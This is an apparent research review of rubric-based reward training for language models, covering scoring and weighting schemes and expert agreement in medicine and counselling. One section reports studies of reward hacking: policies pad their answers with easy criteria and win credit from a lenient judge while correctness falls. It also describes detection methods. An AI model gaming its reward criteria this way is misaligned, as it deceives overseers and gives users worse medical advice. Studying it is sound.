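Language models wrote most of these rubrics, usually from a reference answer, and few came directly from experts. In one comparison on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, a model trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for model-written rubrics based on reference answers and 32.0% for model-written rubrics without them. An expert's knowledge may therefore be nearly as useful in a good reference answer as in a rubric, at least when a language model marks the result.

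#### Negative points

HealthBench allows a criterion to subtract points. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring rule, in which each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The score is the sum of the points for all criteria that apply to the answer, divided by the sum of the positive points alone, and is then clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

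One example concerns a patient with haemophilia, a clotting disorder, who is bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure keeps falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user in the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. It takes away 10 if the answer never directs the user to emergency help. The chatbot mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't tell the user to call for help, so its points come to 7 − 10 = −3. Dividing by the 25 points available gives −0.12, which becomes 0.

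If the chatbot had added the dose, it would have scored (7 + 8 − 10)/25, or 0.2, while still failing to call for help. Another drawback is that the cut-off at 0 gives an answer with a slightly negative total the same score as a disastrous one, so training can't distinguish them.

Another scoring rule, from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), adds points for every fault an answer avoids and divides by all the points, positive and negative. It would give the original haemophilia answer 7/35, or 0.2, instead of 0.

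*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) scores each criterion as +1 if the answer covers it correctly, 0 if the answer leaves it out and −1 if the answer gets it wrong. Unlike a met-or-not-met mark, this score separates omissions from errors. But averaging the scores can lose that distinction. An answer with two correct points and one error gets 1/3, and so does an answer with one correct point and two omissions.

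Such ties matter because the learning algorithm often compares a group of answers to the same prompt and favours those with rewards above the group's average. If all eight answers in a group get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. Zhu and colleagues then had a judge compare the tied answers in pairs, and counted a preference only if the judge chose the same winner in both orders. On the hard part of HealthBench, the policy scored 32.7 with met-or-not-met marks, 36.4 with three-way marks, and 39.0 with three-way marks and tie-breaking. Each score comes from a single training run.

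#### Who sets the weights

The person who sets the weights is often not the person who supplies the ratings, so an expert's judgment can affect the policy through weights that no expert has approved. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, rubric designers give each item up to 10 points according to its clinical and informational importance. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on decisions about hospital patients, uses HealthBench's rule but has a language model assign the points. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model sorts the criteria into categories and the researchers choose the weights.

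The exact weights may matter less than the opening example suggests. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the category labels, the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Weights only change which answer wins when criteria conflict, and on many rubrics the better answer probably wins on most criteria.

The direction of a criterion matters more, and it is easy to get wrong. Gunjal and colleagues say they worded each pitfall so that a good answer meets it. But one pitfall in their published medical example is met when the answer doesn't mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast. A judge that applied this literally, with a weight of +0.9, would reward the omission. It isn't clear whether this affected training, although removing all the pitfalls left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%.

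### Applying criteria in order of priority

A developer can avoid trade-offs between criteria by ranking the criteria in order of importance. If accuracy ranks first, response A wins with an accuracy rating of 5 to B's 3, whatever their other ratings, but B wins if safety ranks first.

Franzone and colleagues built their legal preference pairs from questions with retrieved passages, which sometimes didn't contain the answer. When they did, the researchers compared two responses first on whether they attempted an answer, then on whether the passages supported it, then on correctness and finally on completeness. The first difference decided the winner. When the passages didn't contain the answer, the only criterion was whether the response declined to give one. The researchers discarded ties, which left 1,220 pairs from 3,600 comparisons. Experts had written the questions, but no lawyers checked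 the judge model's labels directly.

A strict priority order is equivalent to an extreme set of weights. On three scales from 1 to 5, weights of 25, 5 and 1 always give the same winner as a strict ranking, because the largest possible lead on the lower two criteria is 4 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 24, while a one-point lead on the first adds 25. An answer rated 5, 1, 1 would beat one rated 4, 5, 5, which few clinicians would want. A priority order works better with coarse labels such as "correct" and "incorrect", which Franzone and colleagues used, because every difference between them is substantial.

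*GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for clinical AI, combines a priority rule with a sum. It adds up weighted criteria and subtracts penalties, but any critical safety error sets the whole score to 0. If failing to call for help counted as a critical error, the haemophilia answer would score 0 no matter how many doses it listed.

Even when the pairs follow a clear rule, a reward model can learn to judge by length instead, because responses that correctly decline to answer tend to be short. When Franzone and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on their original legal pairs, its accuracy on their benchmark rose only from 59.3% to 61.9%. After they rewrote responses to balance the lengths, accuracy reached 81.8%.

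### How policies exploit rubric rewards

Several studies from 2026 show that reward hacking also occurs with rubrics. Rubrics had seemed likely to reduce it, since specific criteria should be harder to satisfy with length and formatting than a vague overall preference.

One weakness of this approach is that the judge may credit an answer for criteria it doesn't meet. Mahmoud and colleagues trained medical policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked its decisions against a panel of three stronger models. When a policy had just started to get credit for a criterion, the panel unanimously rejected that credit in 39% of cases early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, counted claims that the answer only implied, or accepted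 something on roughly the right topic.

A stronger judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. After the policy was trained with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. When it compared the same answers without rubrics, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

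Mahmoud and colleagues point to the rubrics, which gave about 90% of the weight to criteria that an answer could meet by including something and under 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. The panel also consisted of language models, though it agreed with human graders about as well as physicians agree with one another on HealthBench.

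*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each prompt. Appropriateness is its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

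| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |

The policy trained on a weighted sum covered more but gave worse answers. Told "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Changing the weights or shortening the answers didn't help much, but giving each answer one overall score based on the same criteria did. Because the criteria stayed the same, this is a cleaner comparison of explicit and implicit aggregation than the one in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

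Adding up the scores lets easy criteria make up for hard ones. A reminder to drink water may earn as much as the right decision about whether a child needs hospital care, and the policy can produce the reminder every time. The researchers confirmed this incentive before training by editing the model's answers. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

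All-or-nothing groups weaken the policy's incentive to collect isolated easy points. Suppose three criteria are worth one point each, and the policy meets two of them 10% of the time each, independently. If the points are summed, meeting the third criterion always adds 1 point. If the group awards 3 points only when all three are met, meeting the third adds an average of 3 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.03 points.

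Both explanations could be true. Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, and a single overall score recovered 10.7. Most of the loss remained, so gaps in the rubrics could well account for part of it. The untrained model also sets a high baseline for appropriateness, because its cautious answers scored well on that measure while missing most of the detailed requirements. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in creative and other writing, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

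Researchers are trying to catch this kind of gaming earlier. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases to see when a policy starts to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training. The method in *Rubric Dropout* leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so the policy can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge also regrades the policy's answers, and the researchers track how many criteria the training judge accepts but the stronger one rejects. This check misses mistakes that both judges make.

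## How often do experts agree with one another, and with themselves?

Published figures for agreement between experts range from almost zero to above 0.9. Much of that variation comes from how researchers chose the items and what they asked the experts about them, so this section starts with one large study whose design is clear.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long AI-written research reports. For each of 5,651 pairs of reports, three experts chose the one they preferred overall. Any two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three did so on 57.8% of pairs. Coin flips would have produced 50% and 25%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, which is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale.

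Agreement varied by topic. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. The gap is smaller in raw agreement, which would be about 75% for law and 67% for the arts if raters chose each of two options about equally often.

### Agreement across fields

In medicine, researchers often ask raters narrower questions than "which do you prefer?" For *ClinConsensus*, two groups of physicians separately marked the same 2,750 chatbot answers against 30 criteria each. One group had 90 physicians, mostly residents (doctors still in specialist training), and the other had 45 more senior physicians. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers were correct and how difficult each question was. For *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired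 six physicians to rate the correctness, relevance and risk communication of answers to patients' questions.

Several counselling studies concern cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine the thoughts behind their distress. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, asked three licensed CBT practitioners to choose between two replies to a client. Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026), in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, had chatbots draft three replies at each turn and choose one. One draft validated the client's feelings, one asked guiding questions and one offered another perspective. Eight reviewers then kept the chatbot's choice, picked another draft or rejected all three. The reviewers were two professors, a researcher, three psychology graduate students and two industry practitioners, so perhaps only some were therapists.

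In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh et al., 2026), six licensed clinicians compared a chatbot trained for therapy with the model it started from. The two experts in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) rated how far emotional-support replies soothed users, reframed their situation or endorsed their view. The table also includes *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), in which five annotators compared the aesthetic qualities of images, a judgment closer to pure taste.

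| Source | Raters | Items | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ClinConsensus* | 90 physicians against 45 others | 82,500 criteria | Met or not met | Macro-F1 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the chatbot |
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | 10 physicians | 200-item core set | Correctness; difficulty | Krippendorff's alpha 0.60; 0.21 |
| Bologna and colleagues | 6 physicians, 3 per answer | 300 answers | Correctness; relevance; risks | Randolph's kappa 0.74; 0.71; 0.24 |
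| Lv and colleagues | 16 experts, 3 per pair | 5,651 pairs | Better research report | Fleiss' kappa 0.43 |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | 5 annotators | 612 pairs | Better image | Fleiss' kappa 0.37 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | 2 experts | 60 replies | Soothes; reframes; endorses | Kappa 0.80; 0.69; 0.40 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 3 CBT practitioners | 200 pairs | Better reply | Chose the benchmark's answer in 86%, 92% and 94% |
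| Beikzadeh and colleagues | 6 clinicians | 100 pairs | Safer reply; better overall | Fleiss' kappa 0.18; 0.05 |
| Sinha and colleagues | 8 reviewers | 3 transcripts of 10 turns | Best counselling approach | Fleiss' kappa 0.02 to 0.12 |

### Why these figures can't be ranked

The CBT practitioners' figures of 86%, 92% and 94% measure agreement with a label that the researchers had built into each pair, so the table doesn't show that these practitioners agree with one another more than lawyers or physicians do. The preferred reply was the counsellor's original one from a CBT case, and the other came from a language model instructed to commit a subtle fault, such as judging the client or not listening. Spotting a deliberately flawed reply is much easier than choosing between two replies that were both meant to be good. Some practitioners may also have recognised the language model's style.

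All three practitioners chose the same reply in 84% of pairs, and their majority choice matched the benchmark's label in 96%. Together with the individual percentages, this implies that all three disagreed with the label in about eight of the 200 pairs. Kappa between practitioners again depends on how their choices are coded. It is about 0.79 if they are coded as "left" and "right", assuming the replies appeared in random positions, but only about 0.37 if they are coded as "counsellor" and "machine".

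The kappa of 0.048 from Beikzadeh and colleagues is low partly because they labelled each choice by model and their clinicians mostly preferred the trained one. They also counted ties as a separate answer, which gives raters another way to disagree. But the clinicians' agreement was poor even without ties. On overall preference, an individual clinician matched the majority of the others 65.5% of the time, while someone who always chose the trained model would have matched the panel's majority about 70% of the time.

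Researchers can also make a task harder on purpose. Lv and colleagues removed reports with obvious errors and kept only the two best for each question, because a reward model learns little from a pair that anyone could judge. The 16 experts would presumably have agreed more often if each pair had contained one good report and one bad one.

Discarding difficult items raises measured agreement. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, had three computer science PhD students compare AI outputs in text, images, video and audio. They discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the students couldn't reach a consensus. They report an alpha of 0.701, which they may have calculated after removing the items on which the students disagreed.

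Some high figures measure the reliability of a panel's average score. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts scored diagnoses and prescriptions, with an ICC(2,k) from 0.748 for instructions on using the medicine to 0.940 for the Western diagnosis. Reversing the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.37 and 0.76 for a single expert. Although 0.748 looks much higher than the 0.269 for the Stanford psychiatrists, the single-expert figure of 0.37 is not far above it.

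Macro-F1 also needs converting to kappa. Each group of physicians in *ClinConsensus* marked roughly half of the criteria as met, so the average macro-F1 of 0.772 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54. The differences in agreement between chatbots are harder to interpret because different physicians marked different chatbots' answers. The two groups supplied 16 and 31 annotators for DeepSeek V3.2, which had the highest agreement, and 12 and 5 for Kimi K2.5, which had the lowest.

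### Claims that raters can check

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, because the raters and the method stay the same. In most within-study comparisons, experts agree more when they can check a claim against shared knowledge than when they have to choose an approach or follow their taste.

The ten physicians who marked answers to German clinical questions agreed more on whether an answer was correct (alpha 0.60) than on how difficult the question was (alpha 0.21). Among the deep-research experts, agreement was higher in law and science than in daily life and the arts. Published guidelines also seem to increase agreement. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two oncologists reviewed an automatic scorer's verdicts on whether cancer treatment advice followed guidelines, and agreed on 22 of the 25 verdicts they both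 saw. In all three disagreements, one oncologist accepted the scorer's "partial" and the other upgraded it to "correct". They may have agreed more because they saw the same verdict first than they would have if they had marked the advice independently.

An answer can be hard to check, even against a written criterion, if it only hints at what the criterion requires. In *ClinConsensus*, agreement between the two groups of physicians was below a macro-F1 of 0.6 on more than 28% of answers from Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 5% to 7% for the three chatbots with the highest agreement. Many of the contested answers were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or what follow-up the patient needed. One physician may give credit for what is implied while another wants it stated.

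This may also explain why the physicians in *CQA-Eval* agreed so little about whether an answer communicated risks. To apply this criterion, a physician has to decide which risks a good answer would have mentioned, which can't be determined from the answer alone, even though the criterion sounds factual. Bologna and colleagues similarly suggest that judging whether information is missing differs from checking a statement against a reference.

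Counselling often has no reference answer. A client who says "I'm a burden on everyone" might benefit from sympathy or from a question about the evidence for that belief, and competent therapists could choose either. Agreement among the reviewers for Sinha and colleagues was barely above chance when they chose between approaches. They agreed somewhat more when recognising an approach, with an alpha of up to 0.43 on how strongly a reply used guiding questions, but alpha never exceeded 0.20 for validation, which the chatbots used constantly.

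There are exceptions. Kappa was 0.80 for whether a reply was soothing, even though no fact settles that question. It was 0.40 for whether a reply endorsed the user's view, although with only 60 replies the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64. Safety isn't always easy to check either, since kappa for it was 0.184 among licensed clinicians. Agreement probably depends on whether raters can point to something specific in the text and interpret it in the same way, which depends on the wording of the criterion as well as the field.

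### How often experts repeat their own judgments

All these figures compare different people. Researchers much less often ask the same expert to judge the same output twice.

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model score business proposals as particular experts would. Three language-technology researchers and six IT practitioners scored proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, using six criteria: technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need validity, market size and competitive advantage. The test set contained 438 proposals, and a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

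About three months later, the experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of their scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25.0% fell by one. The increases and decreases nearly cancel out, so the experts hadn't simply become more lenient.

Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores they collected the second time, and the percentages could come from as few as eight, so 37.5% isn't a reliable estimate for experts in general. Requiring an exact match is also strict, since many one-point changes wouldn't affect which of two proposals an expert preferred.

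The researchers also gave the experts a questionnaire about their professional background, how they scored each criterion, and why they gave a few examples the scores they did. The researchers put this information into an 8-billion-parameter model using model editing, which changes a small part of a model's parameters.

| Information about the expert | Average exact matches | Experts whose accuracy fell |
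|---|---|---|
| Background only | 29.4% | – |
| Background and stated criteria | 26.3% | 7 of 9 |
| Background, criteria and reasons | 24.3% | 7 of 9 |

Surprisingly, the model predicted an expert's scores less accurately when it was given her criteria. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also point out that the experts answered the questionnaire after scoring, so their answers may be later rationalisations or may describe standards that had changed since the scoring.

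Model editing itself could also be the cause. Researchers developed it mainly to change facts, such as who holds an office, and a longer description may be harder to insert. The experiment used one model and one editing method, so it can't separate these explanations. A more direct test would be to give another human expert the written criteria and see whether she could reproduce the scores.

The model's accuracy also varied by criterion. Averaged over experts and stages of editing, it was between 33% and 37% for technical validity, market size and specificity, and below 10% for competitive advantage, need validity and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to whether an expert can judge the criterion from the proposal alone. This explanation would fit the pattern in the other studies, but it doesn't fit market size well, since they also list market size among the criteria that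 often require outside knowledge. The 4.1% accuracy for innovativeness is worse than random guessing on a ten-point scale. The model was probably scoring consistently too high or too low, so its low accuracy doesn't mean that the experts' views on innovation were unpredictable.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a cleaner test of repeated preferences, using ordinary users. People compared two chatbot answers to their own past questions, where one answer drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the other choices may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. Still, their judgements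 changed even though the answers were written for them and nobody else was better placed to know their preferences.

The closest comparable figures for experts come from *CQA-Eval*. At the end of the study, each of the six physicians rated six answers that they had already rated at the beginning. On the three-point scale that the researchers used for whole answers, it is possible to convert Randolph's kappa back into raw agreement and put the two side by side:

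| Criterion | Same physician, two occasions | Two different physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 97.2% | About 83% |
| Relevance | 86.1% | About 81% |
| Communicating risks | 47.2% | About 49% |

When rating risks, physicians agreed with their own earlier ratings no more often than with their colleagues' ratings. When rating correctness, they nearly always repeated their earlier ratings but disagreed more often with one another, which suggests that some of them held different views. This is weak evidence, because there were only 36 repeated ratings per criterion and the six repeated answers may have been easier or harder to rate than the rest. Bologna and colleagues say the sample is too small to support recommendations.

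### How inconsistency adds to disagreement

Two experts who want exactly the same thing will still disagree sometimes, because each of them occasionally gives an answer that she wouldn't give on another day. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each expert has a settled preference on every pair and reports it with probability c. She repeats her own choice if she reports her preference both times or departs from it both times:

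self-agreement = c² + (1 − c)²

Write s for this self-agreement, and q for the share of pairs on which two experts have the same settled preference. Then:

agreement between experts = q × s + (1 − q) × (1 − s)

If the two experts have identical preferences, q is 1 and they agree with each other exactly as often as each agrees with herself. Nobody retested the 16 deep-research experts, so their 71.4% agreement is compatible with very different amounts of real disagreement:

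| If each expert's self-agreement were | Two experts would share a preference on |
|---|---|
| 100% | 71% of pairs |
| 90% | 77% of pairs |
| 80% | 86% of pairs |
| 71.4% | All pairs |

If experts agreed with themselves 80% of the time, inconsistency would account for half of the observed disagreement. The model is too simple, because it assumes that experts are equally consistent on every pair. The users in the memory study were less consistent when their preference was slight, and experts probably are too. Retests can also overstate consistency if raters remember their first choices.

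Lv and colleagues call the 71.4% agreement between experts a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on their labels. Their own best model reached 65.7%. The limit could be higher than 71.4%, because each label is the majority vote of three experts, which is more reliable than one expert's choice. If every expert had an 83% chance of choosing the better report in every pair, two experts would agree about 71% of the time, but a model that always chose the better report would match the majority label 92% of the time. The limit is 71.4% only if, for every pair, the experts either all agree or choose at random. The real limit is probably between 71.4% and 92%, and having the experts judge the same pairs again would help to estimate it.

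Developers can also monitor raters by repeating items and checking whether each rater gives the same answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds that, under a wide range of conditions, this works better than comparing a rater's labels with an expert's. The advantage is greatest when people are almost evenly split between two answers, because differences between people don't affect the check. Repetition can't detect a consistent bad habit, though, such as always choosing the longer answer.

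## Is expert disagreement error or a difference of professional standards?

When two experts disagree about a response, one may have missed a sentence or might answer differently tomorrow. Both may also have read it carefully and want different things from a chatbot. A second look can correct an oversight, but it won't make experts agree if each would defend her own standard.

Two studies from 2026 suggest opposite answers. In a Stanford study, three psychiatrists rated chatbot responses and seemed to disagree because of their clinical outlooks. The other study used data from 186 physicians who graded responses for HealthBench. They often disagreed, but very little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others.

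### The three psychiatrists

Jafari and colleagues had four chatbots answer invented messages from people with symptoms of conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. The psychiatrists who rated the answers first spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales together, practising on examples and discussing their differences. Each then rated all 360 responses alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which chatbot had written them.

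| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
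| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight ICCs are poor by Cicchetti's standard. The lowest is for boundaries, which covers how clearly a response explains the chatbot's limits and when to seek professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a 2 for boundaries, while rater A used 3, 4 and 5, and carelessness wouldn't produce such regular scores.

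The researchers interviewed the psychiatrists after the rating was finished. C gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, reasoning that a chatbot can't know how isolated its users are or whom they might consult. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

The interviews also showed each psychiatrist's broader outlook. A always asked first whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat and not try again. C stressed cultural context, because advice that works in one community can be wrong in another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that more calibration wouldn't remove it, because agreement would require at least one psychiatrist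 to give up a defensible clinical philosophy.

C's scores for boundaries are good evidence of a settled standard. The evidence for three distinct philosophies is weaker, because each is represented by one person. B treats adults and has 13 years of experience, while A treats children and adolescents and has four, so their ratings could differ for many reasons other than philosophy. The researchers also used the interviews to explain patterns they had already found in the scores.

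Part of the dispute about boundaries may come from the rubric. A score of 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when needed. A response that recommends a therapist but never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. C could have reached a 2 by reading "no disclaimer" literally. A and C would probably have agreed on whether a response contained a disclaimer and whether it recommended professional care. They differed on how much a missing disclaimer should matter, and the scale combined these judgments into one number.

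#### Which way the harm scales run

Jafari and colleagues describe the two harm scales inconsistently. In their methods and rubric, 5 is the best score and means no foreseeable harm, but in their results they treat higher scores as more harm. They therefore conclude that C, who gave the highest harm scores, found the responses more dangerous and less adequate than the other raters did, and they call this a unified clinical framework.

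The rubric's direction is much more plausible. If 5 were the harmful end, C's average severity score of 4.73 would mean a typical response came close to causing death or irreversible injury. C said in the interview that the harm was often a missed opportunity to direct someone to appropriate help, which fits a score of 4 in the rubric, "minor omissions".

On that reading, C saw the least harm of the three, and B saw the most. C could still have had a coherent view, for example that the responses were safe but impersonal and unclear about what a chatbot is, but the paper attributes a different view to C. B also gave lower safety scores than A, which fits poorly with the description of A as the "safety-first" psychiatrist.

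#### What the negative alpha means

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as a sign that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low, but a constant difference in strictness alone can make alpha negative. Suppose two raters give every response a 4 and a third gives every response a 2. Two of the three rater pairs disagree on every response, so the observed disagreement is 2/3. Two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset differ with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, which is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is then 1 − (2/3)/(4/9) = −0.5, although none of these raters ranks any response above another.

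The paper also reports that when A gave a response 4 for boundaries, C gave it 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave 2 to 92% of all responses, so the 96% figure adds little evidence.

#### Suicide and ADHD

The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses to people with suicidal thoughts than about responses to people with ADHD. The mean absolute deviation, the average distance between a rating and the three raters' mean, was 0.598 for suicide and 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues call this a high-stakes paradox because guidance on suicide is more detailed.

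Disagreement was higher for suicide than for ADHD by about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256. The figure for each comes from only 36 responses, and choosing ADHD for the comparison makes the gap look more certain than it is, because ADHD had the lowest disagreement of the listed risk types. Disagreement was marginally higher for hallucinations (0.602) than for suicide. It is reasonable to conclude that high stakes didn't reduce disagreement among the psychiatrists, but the evidence that they increased it is modest.

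### The 186 physicians

The HealthBench data contain 60,896 physician judgments of whether a response met one of 34 criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) treats each combination of conversation, response and criterion as a case. There were 29,511 cases, nearly all judged by exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

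To find out where the variation came from, they fitted a model similar to the one behind the ICC. In this model, each label (1 for met, 0 for not met) is the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the physician, an adjustment for the criterion and a remainder.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

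The psychiatrists' ICCs give the share of variation that comes from the responses, so low values mean poor agreement. The physicians' 2.4% is instead the share that comes from the raters, so a low value means that they were about equally strict. The variance between physicians was 0.0043, which gives a standard deviation of 0.066, so a typical physician marked criteria as met about 7 percentage points more or less often than average.

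Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the shares using three terms from a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors. Level noise is a consistent difference in leniency, as when one physician is harder to satisfy than her colleagues on everything. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, as when a physician is always strict about chest pain and relaxed about rashes, even if her average is normal. Occasion noise is inconsistency within one person, who might mark the same response differently at another time.

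"Noise" is a misleading word for some of this disagreement. Suppose one physician wants every answer to list the warning signs of an emergency, and another thinks long lists frighten patients. They could mark the same number of criteria as met and still disagree constantly, each for reasons they would defend. Their level noise would be zero, and their disagreement would count as pattern noise. The 2.4% therefore rules out large differences in leniency but not differences in professional standards.

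#### How much of the unexplained share is disagreement

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the entire unexplained 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the case itself. Even when every physician agrees that one response clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, the difference between the two responses is counted as unexplained.

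The disagreement rate gives a rough correction. With labels of 0 and 1, the variance between physicians within a case is half the rate at which two of them disagree. That rate is about 22%, so the variance is about 0.11, or 61% of the total of 0.181. The other 39% must come from real differences between cases. The criterion accounts for at most 15.8 percentage points of this, so at least 23 points of the "unexplained" share are differences between cases that physicians agree on. Pattern and occasion noise make up at most about 59% of the total variation, still far more than leniency does.

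Some of the criterion's share may also be disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician treated each criterion, that term accounted for about half of the criterion's 15.8% and left the remainder unchanged. Some physicians may have been strict on particular criteria, much as rater C was on boundaries. The result may also be an artefact, since the model doesn't fully separate physician effects from criterion effects.

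Nobody knows how the rest divides between pattern and occasion noise, because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are that inconsistent about chatbot answers, occasion noise could account for much of what looks like a difference of opinion.

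#### Missing context and medical uncertainty

For 8,526 of the cases, other physicians had already classified the uncertainty in the user's question. Some questions were ambiguous or left out necessary information, which Borgohain and Mariathas call reducible uncertainty. Others were clear but had no settled medical answer.

| Type of question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
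| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguity multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. When a question leaves out the patient's age or other medicines, physicians have to fill in those details themselves, and they may do so differently. Rater B gave the same explanation for disagreement among the psychiatrists. Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), perhaps because physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled agree that a good answer should say so.

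Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. A percentage of this kind is nearly always low when the outcome is a yes or no that depends partly on chance, so the rates in the table give a better idea of the effect's practical size. If questions with missing context had the same 13.2% disagreement rate as clear ones, about 500 of the roughly 1,640 disagreements (31%) would disappear. This assumes that the missing information causes the disagreement, but the comparison isn't an experiment, and incomplete questions may also attract criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the chatbot should have asked for more details.

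### Why the two studies look so different

With only three raters, one unusual person can shape the result. Without rater C, the largest gap between averages on boundaries falls from 1.69 points to 0.28. Jafari and colleagues report a narrow confidence interval for their pooled ICC, from 0.245 to 0.293, and call the estimate stable. It is presumably stable for these three psychiatrists, but we can't tell from three people how much another three would differ. In HealthBench, by contrast, removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

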